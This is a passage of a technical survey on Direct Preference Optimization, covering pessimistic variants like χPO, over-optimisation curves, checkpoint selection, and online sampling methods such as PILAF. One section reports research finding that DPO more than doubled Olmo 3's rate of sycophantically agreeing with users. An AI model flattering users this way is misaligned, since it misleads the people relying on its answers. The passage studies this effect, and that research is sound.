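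Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build pessimism into DPO by changing the penalty. For a policy π, let C(π) be the average of π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) over its own responses. This is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy, apart from a constant shift and scale. If a learned reward has average squared error ε on the reference policy's responses, its average absolute error on π's responses is at most

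√(C(π) ε).

A penalty on C(π) therefore grows with the possible error. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely as before. Under the chi-squared penalty, it can make a response at most roughly 11 times as likely.

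The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO, replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. The theoretical version also clips the margin at twice the largest possible reward, so even if every label for a pair favors the same response, those labels stop increasing the margin once it reaches that limit.

Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of any given policy's by at most order √(C/n), where C is that policy's coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. The reference policy has C = 1, so with enough data χPO can't end up much worse than the model it started from. The theorem assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that response pairs are sampled from the reference policy, that implicit rewards are bounded, and that the network can represent the best policy under the new penalty. The bound also omits a constant factor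 that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can have this kind of guarantee without the Bradley–Terry assumption.

One example shows how the change helps. The reference policy produces a safe response with reward 0.5 half the time. Two rare responses have probability 1/(2n) each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and the remaining probability goes to another response with reward 0. The policy can represent only two reward functions, which differ in which rare response has reward 1. A dataset of n comparisons may well contain neither rare response, which leaves no evidence for choosing between the two functions. The table gives expected reward for n = 100 and β = 0.1.

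| Policy | If the guess is wrong | If the guess is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| χPO | 0.47 | 0.50 |

After a wrong guess, DPO writes the worthless rare response 60% of the time, compared with 3% for χPO. If both guesses are equally likely, DPO's average is slightly higher, at 0.50 compared with 0.48 for χPO. χPO's advantage here is avoiding a bad outcome, which matters more when a developer trains one model and has to use it.

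In experiments on summarisation with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, Huang and colleagues compared the two methods' win rates after different amounts of training.

| β | Passes over the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

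With β = 0.05 and one pass over the data, a standard setting for DPO, the difference between DPO and χPO is within the noise. DPO gets worse with more training or a smaller β, as expected if margins keep growing. χPO is much more stable, though it also gets worse by the fourth pass at β = 0.05. χPO's ideal endpoint, like IPO's, isn't π*, because its stronger penalty is designed to keep the policy closer to the data.

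Later work relaxes the assumptions about the data. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses ratings as well as comparisons to obtain guarantees that require the data to cover only one good policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes PEPO, a pessimistic variant with the same kind of guarantee even when the policy that produced the pairs is unknown. However, in PEPO's bound for strong regularisation, the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous when the responses are whole texts.

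## What do measured training runs show?

In theory, DPO can improve a model steadily, make it worse before making it better, or leave it worse than it started. To find out which happens in practice, researchers have to sample and score responses from several checkpoints of the same run. Sometimes the score is a known reward, such as a classifier's output or the result of running a program's tests. More often, a judge model compares each response with a fixed alternative, and the score is the win rate, the share of comparisons that the trained model wins. Most of the detailed measurements date from 2023 and 2024 and use models that are small by current standards.

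### A favourable early test

In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews. A sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and also served as the true reward. They did 22 runs across several methods, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and four KL targets for PPO, and scored each run every 100 steps until it converged. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, even compared with PPO trained on the classifier's own scores instead of a learned reward.

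That last result comes from PPO's optimisation, not its objective. A policy π with the same KL divergence as π* incurs the same penalty, so J(π) ≤ J(π*) means that π* earns at least as much reward. The target policies for different values of β therefore trace the best attainable curve of reward against KL divergence. The objective of PPO with the true reward is maximised on this curve, but the trained policies fell short of it.

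The comparison doesn't show that each DPO run ended at the target policy for its own β. In the earlier example with two responses, any policy that writes A more than 20% but less than 100% of the time is the target for some β, so a run that overshot its own target would still lie on the best curve. Plotting the checkpoints of many runs together also hides whether reward rose from one checkpoint to the next.

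The Reddit summarization task had no known reward, so GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% and PPO 26%.

When GPT-4 compared summaries from DPO and PPO, the winner depended on its prompt. It preferred DPO's summaries 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time with a simpler prompt. Human raters preferred DPO's 58% of the time in direct comparisons with PPO's. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 67% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (65%).

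Rafailov and colleagues also tracked a dialogue model's win rate during training. The win rate peaked quickly and then fell slightly, and they asked whether the drop was a sign of over-optimisation.

### Runs that peak early and then decline

A larger study in 2024 found that it often was. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose loss on a pair is zero once the pair's margin reaches 1. They scored several checkpoints within a single pass over the data, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as a proxy for reward.

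Win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. With small values of β, which let the policy move far from the reference, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of the pass. After that, win rate fell while KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once. The largest model's fell less, and with IPO it barely fell. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO, d(a − b log d), also fit these curves well, though a quadratic in d fit about as well.

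Exact target policies could not produce a curve that rises and then falls. As β decreases, the target policy moves away from the reference policy, and the average of any score h(r) changes with 1/β at the rate

Cov_π*(h(r), r).

This can't be negative if h increases with reward, and the chance of beating a fixed summary does increase with reward. So if the judge and the training labels reflected the same reward, the checkpoints past the peak were not the target policy for any β. In this study the two may have reflected different rewards, because people labelled the training pairs and GPT-4 judged the results.

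Win rate is also an imperfect substitute for average reward. Suppose a model's responses to two prompts each earn 1 more reward than the alternatives, so the model wins 73% of comparisons. If one gap grows to 5 and the other falls to −2, the average gap rises from 1 to 1.5, but the win rate falls to 56%.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed the mismatch between labels and judge by using the same reward model, as the true reward, to label the training summaries and score the results. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for two passes over the data and repeated each run with three random seeds. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. Adding a supervised term or a length penalty didn't prevent the decline. Of the existing methods they tested, only χPO avoided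 it, which is consistent with its stability in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

Nguyen and colleagues propose reweighting pairs to imitate sampling them from the current model, as Cho considered, but with a cap on large weights. With this method, win rate kept rising or levelled off, and the policy stayed much closer to the reference policy. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the weighted method's responses to the dataset's preferred responses 74% of the time, compared with 71% for ordinary DPO.

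But the weights probably didn't help by imitating fresh samples, since reweighting old pairs can't supply labels for responses outside the dataset. The average ratio of current to original probability also fell during training, so the old pairs had less and less influence, and at β = 0.01 the policy stopped moving at a KL divergence of about 30. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping.

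### Can the loss or ranking accuracy reveal the peak?

Training already produces the loss and the implicit-reward accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin), but these don't seem to identify the best checkpoint. In the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues, neither had much relationship with win rate for DPO or SLiC. For IPO, accuracy and win rate were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both. Among models of the same size, the relationship disappeared.

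Chen and colleagues studied a stricter measure, ranking accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the publicly available preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly. Zephyr and Tülu 2, two 7-billion-parameter models trained with DPO, both ranked only 42% of pairs correctly on one dataset. Dividing log-probabilities by response length raised this to 54% and 53%.

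By their calculation, a model that had reached the optimum, π*, would typically have ranked about 99% of the pairs correctly. That figure is probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote by a few judges as a near-certain preference. This weakens the evidence that training stops far from π*.

They also trained GPT-2, a Pythia model and Llama 2 7B on a public dialogue dataset, with three random seeds each, and followed the individual runs. In the Pythia run that they describe in detail, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the time its loss on held-out pairs was lowest. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only after that, when the model was already overfitting.

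Held-out loss can also keep falling while a model's own responses get worse. During a single pass of DPO on a Pythia model, win rate and ranking accuracy rose together at first. Later the win rate fell, while accuracy at ranking other models' responses kept rising and the loss on test pairs kept falling. Ordinary overfitting would have raised the test loss.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind found a similar split between judging responses and writing them. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, they trained policies with the IPO loss, either on a fixed dataset (offline) or on pairs sampled from the current policy (online). Offline training raised the policy's accuracy at picking the preferred response in the fixed pairs from chance to between 60% and 70%. Online training left it slightly below 50%, yet the online policies wrote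 better responses.

Tang and colleagues also checked whether each policy's implicit reward could predict which of the policy's own responses was better. An optimal policy's implicit reward should do this, because it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward. None of the policies did significantly better than guessing, whether trained online or offline, and they concluded that all of them were probably far from optimal. The test may be somewhat harsh, since two responses from a well-trained policy can be almost equally good, but it is one of the few published checks on whether training reached the optimal policy, and it doesn't require knowing Z(x).

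### When careful tuning reverses the ranking

Early results suggested that DPO was both simpler and better than PPO. Xu and colleagues challenged this in 2024 with a carefully tuned PPO. The table shows their results for two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models and a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama.

| Task and measure | Supervised model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.718 |
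| Safety dataset: safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Safety dataset: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | 1.69 |
| CodeContests: programming problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 22.4% |

In the dialogue task, DPO clearly improved on the supervised model, and PPO did better still. GPT-4 rated PPO's response better in 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

The helpfulness comparison is less fair to DPO than it looks. The dataset's labels favoured the more helpful response only when both responses were safe, and otherwise favoured the safer one. DPO's figures in the table are identical to those of a run for which Xu and colleagues had removed every pair in which both responses were safe, leaving no helpfulness labels to learn from. A DPO run that kept those pairs scored 2.46 for helpfulness, but only 80.8% of its responses were safe.

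On the programming problems, DPO failed in a way that theory permits. Tests determine whether a solution is correct, so no judge model is involved. After one pass over pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved none of the problems. Its reward was lower than the supervised model's, so its J was lower too for any β. Xu and colleagues don't establish which mechanism was responsible, but several features of the setup would each make such a collapse easier. The training programs came from people rather than the model, correct solutions are rare among all possible texts, and the loss can fall while both programs in a pair become less likely.

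PPO also had an advantage here that it doesn't have on ordinary preference data. Its reward came from testing its own programs, so there was no learned reward model for it to exploit. DPO trained only on the stored programs. The result is therefore strong evidence against running DPO this way on code, but weaker evidence about how the two losses compare when both have the same information.

PPO could fail badly as well. On APPS, another set of programming problems, the supervised model solved 38.6% of the introductory ones within five attempts. PPO with a batch size of 64 cut this to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages restored it to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy brought it to 44.4%. Normalisation and larger batches make the gradient estimates more reliable. Moving the reference policy changes the objective, because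 the KL penalty no longer holds the policy near its starting point.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Implementation explains part of the disagreement between the 2023 and 2024 results. A researcher who compared DPO with the untuned PPO on APPS could easily have concluded that reinforcement learning was harmful. In the 2023 dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used a publicly available PPO model and couldn't find settings at which it beat the base model. They then used the best of 128 sampled responses as a rough substitute for a good PPO run. They did tune PPO in the film-review task, so poor implementation is a less convincing explanation there.

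The preference pairs also came from different sources. The film-review pairs came from the supervised model that DPO started from, and the summary pairs came from a similar model. Xu and colleagues' safety experiments started with a model trained on unrelated instructions, which gave safe responses only 55.4% of the time after DPO. Supervised training on the safety dataset's safe responses before DPO raised this to 71.8%. PPO reached 99.5% from the same starting model without that extra training.

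The tasks also differ in how many outputs would succeed, since a film review can be positive in many ways but few possible programs are correct.

An inaccurate reward model can make PPO perform worse than DPO. In the experiments of *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO did badly because it exploited errors in its reward model, and DPO beat it. A reinforcement learning method with stronger protection against such errors beat both. Whether DPO beats reinforcement learning therefore depends heavily on which reinforcement learning method it is compared with.

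Tang and colleagues isolated the effect of the data source more cleanly by using the same loss online and offline. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, which they treated as the ground truth, and then trained 770-million-parameter policies. In the online runs, they labelled new samples with a smaller preference model trained on the same relabelled pairs. Both kinds of training improved the policy at first and later made it worse, but online training generally did better at the same KL divergence. Its best checkpoints beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, even though the researchers searched over learning rates, values of β and training lengths only for the offline runs.

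Two further tests by Tang and colleagues rule out the simple explanations that online training does better because it sees different responses or better ones. First, they saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on them offline. This policy saw exactly the same responses as the online one, but on most datasets it did little better than a policy trained on the original data. Second, they built a dataset from the responses of a finished online policy, which were much better than those in the original data. Training on it barely improved the supervised model.

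In the ideal setting, neither change should matter, because any set of pairs that links all the responses leads to the same minimiser. In these runs, it helped to have at least one response in each pair come from the starting model. Larger policies narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly, even at 11 billion parameters. These experiments used IPO, so they don't measure DPO directly, though Tang and colleagues expected DPO to behave similarly.

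### Verifiable rewards in a recent experiment

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 publish a task's verifiable reward across many DPO runs. One small study that does is *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), in which Jiaqiang Tang trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle simulated customer-service requests. The benchmark, tau2-bench, checks whether the model's actions left the booking system or customer database in the correct state.

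The 161 training pairs came from the model's own attempts. Each pair starts where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task took different actions, and DPO treats the successful attempt's action as the preferred one. A planning system that guided the model's choice of tools raised average reward from 0.304 to 0.338, and the best DPO version raised it to 0.355. After DPO, the model did better on 40 airline and retail tasks and worse on 25.

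This small gain is weak evidence. If the model attempted each of the 375 tasks once, the standard error of an average near 0.35 would be about 0.025, which is larger than the gain from DPO. Repeated attempts and comparisons on the same tasks would reduce this error. But Tang also chose the best of 16 configurations and took the training pairs from the same benchmark tasks, so the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

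Of the 16 configurations, those that kept the implicit reward of the preferred actions positive improved the true reward. In those where this implicit reward became negative, meaning the preferred actions were less likely than at the start, the model lost abilities it already had, even though the margins were larger.

This fits the earlier point that falling likelihoods are more likely to do harm when few responses are correct, as is often true for a customer-service agent. Prompts also mattered, since reward fell in an earlier version where DPO training omitted the planning instructions that the model received in use.

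### DPO in current training recipes

Published recipes often use DPO as a middle stage. The open models Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 both go through supervised training, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, which starts from the DPO checkpoint and uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, shows that further supervised training on the preferred answers made the model worse, while DPO on those answers paired with weaker ones made it better. The contrast between answers evidently provided useful information that the preferred answers alone did not. Reinforcement learning also gave better results when it started from the DPO model than from the supervised one.

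These pairs are far from the on-policy ideal. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in about 125,000 of them, an answer from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is automatically preferred to one from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. A GPT judge labeled another 125,000. DPO works on this data, which is good evidence that a run can succeed despite a mismatch between data and policy.

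It can still have side effects that don't show up in average scores. The same paper measured how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model sycophantically agreed with users. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on the large-against-small pairs alone raised it more than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone. When labels record which model wrote an answer, DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the larger model, including unwanted habits. DPO could therefore fit the labels perfectly and still lower the reward developers care about.

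The training is short. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of training-data detection, ran DPO for one pass over the data and reinforcement learning for 450 steps in its own version of the Olmo 3 pipeline. Its DPO learning rate rose briefly to one millionth and then decreased steadily. The DPO run used β = 5, whereas the usual value is 0.1. These values may not be comparable, because some recipes, including Tülu 3's, divide each log-probability by the response's length, and β in that version isn't comparable with β in ordinary DPO.

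Other recipes change the loss. Llama's adds a supervised term, which Liu and colleagues describe as a way to stabilise training and keep the preferred responses likely. But this term generally moves the minimiser away from π*.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The most common precaution is to stop early. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, lists early stopping and a stronger KL penalty as remedies for over-optimisation. A single pass over the training data is a sensible upper limit, but it doesn't guarantee a good checkpoint, since the runs with small β peaked well before the first pass ended. Engineers therefore need to save checkpoints during the pass and score responses sampled from each one and from the starting model.

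Sampling error makes small differences between checkpoints hard to detect. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, and the difference between two independent measurements has a standard error of about 3.2. Reducing the error of the difference to 1 point takes about 5,000 prompts per checkpoint. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint helps, but the published curves still can't show that reward increased at every step, although they can reveal a large rise or fall. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high, so an engineer who uses it to pick a checkpoint should measure that checkpoint again on new prompts.

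Training logs are still useful as warnings. A rapidly growing KL divergence is a reason to sample from the model sooner, and so is a large drop in the probability of preferred responses on a task with few correct answers.

When the true reward is available, as in mathematics or programming, engineers can also estimate which checkpoint is closer to π*. They need only the average reward of each checkpoint's samples and the average of log(π/π_ref) on those samples, which estimates the KL divergence. Together these give J, and by the yardstick identity

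KL(π₂‖π*) − KL(π₁‖π*) = (J(π₁) − J(π₂))/β.

The unknown Z(x) cancels when we compare two checkpoints on the same prompts. For example, if β = 0.1 and the checkpoints have average rewards of 0.60 and 0.64 and KL divergences from the reference model of 1 and 2, their values of J are 0.50 and 0.44. The second checkpoint earns more reward, but its KL divergence from the target policy is 0.6 larger. A developer who wants the most correct answers would choose the second checkpoint, while one who chose β to protect the model's other abilities would choose the first.

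## Does training on fresh pairs from the current model restore steady improvement?

DPO can lower reward because its pairs stay the same while the policy changes. One remedy is to sample new pairs from the current model during training. Each step then resembles a policy gradient step on J, at least when reward gaps are small. Some versions also replace the reference policy along the way, which changes the target.

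### Online and iterative DPO

Both methods repeat the same loop.

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
2. Ask a judge which response is better.
3. Take one or more gradient steps on the DPO loss for these pairs.
4. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

Online DPO samples a new batch for every gradient step. In each round, iterative DPO collects pairs for a large set of prompts and trains on all of them before sampling again. Both treat the sampled responses as fixed data during step 3, so they leave out the extra gradient term that Cho proposed. The reference policy either stays the same throughout or is replaced by the current policy each round.

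If the reference policy is fixed, fresh pairs don't change the ideal endpoint, π*. They still affect how the policy changes during training, and where it ends up when the data are incomplete or the network can't represent π*.

### When a DPO step follows the policy gradient

Suppose both responses come from the current policy. Averaged over pairs and labels, a DPO step moves the parameters along

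β × the sum over i and j of π(i)π(j)(σ(r_i − r_j) − σ(h_ij))(∇log π(i) − ∇log π(j)),

where h_ij is again the implicit reward of i minus that of j. If both gaps are small, the difference between the two logistic terms is close to ((r_i − r_j) − h_ij)/4. Multiplying out the sum and using the fact that the derivatives of the log-probabilities average to zero leaves

(β/2) ∇J.

A short step therefore raises J, and this holds for a network as well as for a table of probabilities.

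The one-parameter policy from the section on limited capacity benefits from fresh pairs. Training on a fixed dataset of mostly middle–worst comparisons lowered its expected reward from 1.00 to 0.90. With exact online DPO and β = 1, θ moves steadily from 0 to about −0.87. Expected reward rises to 1.36 and J rises to 1.15, which matches, to two decimal places, the highest J this policy can reach.

### What breaks the match

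The logistic function flattens out at large reward gaps, so the push on a pair doesn't grow in proportion to its gap. At the start of training, a pair with a gap of 1 gets 92% of the push that exact proportionality would require, a pair with a gap of 5 gets 39%, and a pair with a gap of 10 gets 20%. In the earlier example with rewards of 100, 0 and −1, the first step used pairs from the current policy, and expected reward still fell.

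The win rate does rise in that example. When the policy equals the reference policy, every σ(h_ij) is one half, and the DPO step is exactly a policy gradient step in which a response's reward is its chance of beating another response from the current model. This holds for reward gaps of any size. But the win rate can rise while reward falls, if a rare, excellent response becomes less likely and responses that win narrowly become more likely.

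Stale samples cause a different error. During a round of iterative DPO, only the first step uses pairs from the current policy. Later steps weight each pair by how often an older policy would have written it. In Tang and colleagues' replay experiment with the IPO loss, a new policy trained offline on an online run's pairs did much worse than the online run, which suggests that timing matters. Policy gradient methods that reuse samples have the same problem. Yao and colleagues, in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, recommend limiting each policy update and deliberately shaping the data distribution when samples don't come from the current policy.

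Label noise is less harmful online than in a fixed dataset. If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, a single label per pair gives the right gradient on average, and a later sample of the same two responses can receive the opposite label. This keeps margins from growing without limit, which happens when training repeats a single label. But individual steps can still lower J, and when reward gaps are small enough for DPO to match the policy gradient, labels carry little information. With a reward gap of 0.2, judges choose the better response 55% of the time, and it takes about 100 labels to reduce the sampling error to five percentage points, the size of that response's advantage over chance.

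Systematic label errors also change the policy that training converges to, and more labels don't correct this. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a true reward gap of 1 produces a margin of only 0.78, and a gap of 3 produces a margin of 1.83.

### PILAF: sampling to undo the logistic function

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, change how the model samples pairs so that the DPO gradient stays closer to that of J. They define two variants of the current policy using its implicit reward r_θ:

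- π⁺, proportional to π exp(r_θ), favours responses that training has already made more likely.
- π⁻, proportional to π exp(−r_θ), favours those that it has made less likely.

Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from π. The others contain one response from π⁺ and one from π⁻. With the right mixture and weights, the total weight on a pair is proportional to

π(i)π(j)(1 + cosh h_ij), where cosh h = (eʰ + e⁻ʰ)/2.

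This works because the slope of the logistic function at h is 1/(2 + 2 cosh h). For a pair with an implicit gap of 4, the slope is about 14 times smaller than at zero, and the sampler gives that pair about 14 times the weight. The two effects cancel, so the gradient of the DPO loss equals −∇J times a positive constant, plus a second-order error.

The error is small when the implicit gaps are close to the true gaps, even if both are large. But at the start of training every implicit gap is zero, so PILAF is the same as ordinary on-policy sampling and can't prevent the first step from lowering expected reward in the example with a reward of 100.

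Feng and colleagues also analyse finite data. If the network can represent the true reward, PILAF's estimates are most precise in the directions where J is most sensitive, and the shortfall from J(π*) is of order d/n for d parameters and n comparisons. That bound is not very informative for a network with billions of parameters. Their formula is still useful for choosing pairs, because it shows that a comparison provides the most information when the two responses are similar in quality but affect the parameters differently.

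The practical version draws half the pairs from π and half from the two variants, which it approximates one token at a time. For π⁺, it multiplies the current model's logits by 1 + β and subtracts β times the reference model's logits. For π⁻, it reverses the signs on β. Using equal halves requires treating the variants' normalising constants as 1. The paper justifies this on the grounds that exp(r_θ) is close to 1 when β is small. But in its iterative run, the KL divergence reached 25 with β = 0.1, so the average implicit reward was 2.5 and the constant for π⁺ was at least e²·⁵, or about 12. The mixture depends only on the product of the two constants, which might still be near 1, but small β alone doesn't ensure this.

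The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward, both to label pairs during training and to score the results on about 8,550 test prompts. The policy was Llama-3.1-8B after supervised training, and the reference policy stayed fixed. All the iterative runs started from the same model, which had already completed one round, and all the online runs also shared a starting policy. "Best and worst of eight" means the samples with the highest and lowest reward out of eight, according to the policy's own implicit reward.

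| Setting | Source of pairs | Reward | KL divergence | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative | Current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Iterative | Best and worst of eight | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| Iterative | One current, one reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| Iterative | PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |
| Online | Current policy | −4.96 | 21.50 | −7.11 |
| Online | Best and worst of eight | −5.54 | 12.35 | −6.77 |
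| Online | One current, one reference | −6.42 | 16.46 | −8.07 |
| Online | PILAF | −4.88 | 15.42 | −6.42 |

The paper reports J as −8.96 in the second-to-last row, but its own reward and KL divergence give −8.07. The method in that row also used a modified loss.

These are among the few published runs that report J, so the yardstick identity applies directly. PILAF's online policy ended 6.9 closer to π* in KL divergence than the policy trained on ordinary fresh pairs, and its iterative policy ended 13.8 closer. The online policies earned nearly equal rewards, so most of PILAF's gain there came from a lower KL divergence from the reference model. In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with roughly 40% less training.

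Feng and colleagues also started online training from a policy that had overfitted a fixed dataset. With ordinary fresh pairs, its KL divergence grew quickly while its reward improved less and less. With PILAF, the divergence fluctuated at first, but the policy ended with higher reward and much lower divergence. So fresh pairs alone don't reliably correct a policy that has overfitted during offline training.

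### How quickly can online DPO converge?

Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, measure progress by the largest difference between a true reward gap and the corresponding implicit gap. They assume a tabular policy, exact gradients, Bradley–Terry judges and rewards between 0 and 1. If both responses come from a uniform distribution over all possible responses, the largest error after T steps is at most

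0.588ᵀ.

They also construct a case with three responses in which uniform sampling can't do better than shrink the error by a roughly constant factor per step. Their mixed sampler uses the same correction as PILAF, but starts from uniform sampling instead of the current policy. Its bound is

0.611^(2ᵀ − 1),

so the error is roughly squared at each step. After five steps, the bounds are 0.07 for uniform sampling and about 0.0000002 for the mixed sampler. With noisy gradients, a version of the mixed sampler that rejects some extreme pairs quickly brings the typical error down to at most 14 times the noise scale, provided the noise is small enough.

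With uniform sampling, J rises at every short step if the policy is tabular and reward gaps are small, even though the pairs aren't on-policy. All the implicit gaps then close at the same rate, so the policy passes through the target policies for steadily smaller values of β until it reaches the intended one. In the example with rewards of 100, 0 and −1, equal numbers of each comparison also raise reward at the first step, while on-policy pairs lower it. But nobody can train a language model this way, because almost every text drawn uniformly from all possible texts is gibberish.

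For language models, Shi and colleagues therefore replaced the uniform distribution with one based on the current policy. They tested this method on two sets of prompts, using the same reward model to label the pairs and score the responses. The table gives average reward on test prompts, over three random seeds.

| Source of pairs | Safe-RLHF, round 2 | Safe-RLHF, round 3 | Iterative-Prompt, round 2 | Iterative-Prompt, round 3 |
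|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −1.53 | −1.37 | 1.46 | 2.10 |
| Current policy | −1.49 | −0.99 | 2.04 | 3.13 |
| One from each | −1.58 | −1.04 | 2.19 | 2.49 |
| Mixed sampler | −1.49 | −0.90 | 2.05 | 3.32 |

Every method scored higher than the reference model, which scored −2.32 on Safe-RLHF and −0.64 on Iterative-Prompt, and every method kept improving in the third round. These averages don't show whether reward ever fell within a round.

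After three rounds, the mixed sampler's win rate against the reference model was 7.4 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's on Safe-RLHF and 5.4 points higher on Iterative-Prompt. Most of this gain came from using fresh pairs, since the mixed sampler beat plain on-policy sampling by only 2.4 and 0.9 points, and the 0.9-point difference is within the variation between seeds.

### Replacing the reference policy changes the target

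When each round adopts the current policy as its reference, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest model instead of the original one. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, use the closed form of one such round for a method that trains on reward-model scores. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current policy π_t is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(r(y)/β).

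They note that this update, known as mirror descent, is a standard tool in optimisation. An exact round of DPO with Bradley–Terry judges reaches the same policy. Applying the formula k times, starting from the original reference, gives

π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(k r(y)/β).

So k exact rounds multiply the reward's weight by k, which has the same effect as one round with β divided by k. The table applies this to the earlier example with β = 1. In that example, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and the original reference policy writes A 20% of the time.

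| Completed rounds | Chance of A | J measured from the original reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 40% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 83% | −0.10 |
| 5 | 97% | −0.48 |

Raw reward rises in every round, as the earlier formula for the target policy's gain implies. But the original J peaks after one round and falls below its starting value after two. With enough rounds, the model always writes A, however large β is. A developer who only wants more reward may welcome this, but β no longer preserves the original model's variety.

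One compromise is to move the reference only part of the way toward the current policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies references proportional to π_t^α π_ref^(1−α), where α = 0 keeps the original reference and α = 1 replaces it with the current policy. If the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, the reward's weight approaches 1/(β(1 − α)) after many rounds. Setting α to 0.9 therefore eventually has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

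### When sampling itself changes the answer

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that DPO's ideal endpoint depends on where the pairs come from unless the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. When they don't fit, DPO matches each response's average win rate against the sampled opponents, so changing the opponents changes the policy even with unlimited data.

The policy IPO learns depends on the opponents, meaning the responses that each response is compared with, even when judges follow the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time, and both almost always beat C. Against opponents drawn equally from all three, A wins 74% of comparisons and B wins 59%. If nearly all the opponents are A or B, A wins about 62% and B about 38%. The gap between A and B grows by half, so IPO separates their probabilities more strongly. As a model improves, its own samples contain fewer responses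 like C, so repeated on-policy rounds can keep concentrating the policy on the best responses. For DPO, the paper proves a weaker result: moving the samples slightly towards a uniform distribution reduces a weighted average of the gaps when those gaps are large.

Repeated rounds can also fail to settle. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. No reward function fits these preferences, and the balanced policy gives each response one third. Let λ be the share of sampled responses that comes from the current policy, with the rest drawn uniformly. If each round trains to the exact minimum of the DPO loss, the policy moves away from the balanced one and keeps oscillating when

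α² + (16/3)(aλ/β)² > 1.

Full replacement of the reference (α = 1) always meets this condition, and a fixed reference can meet it too. With a fixed reference, if each response beats the next only 60% of the time and all samples come from the current policy, the rounds oscillate for any β below about 0.23, which includes the usual value of 0.1. At β = 0.1, keeping λ below about 0.43 would stabilise the rounds near the balanced policy.

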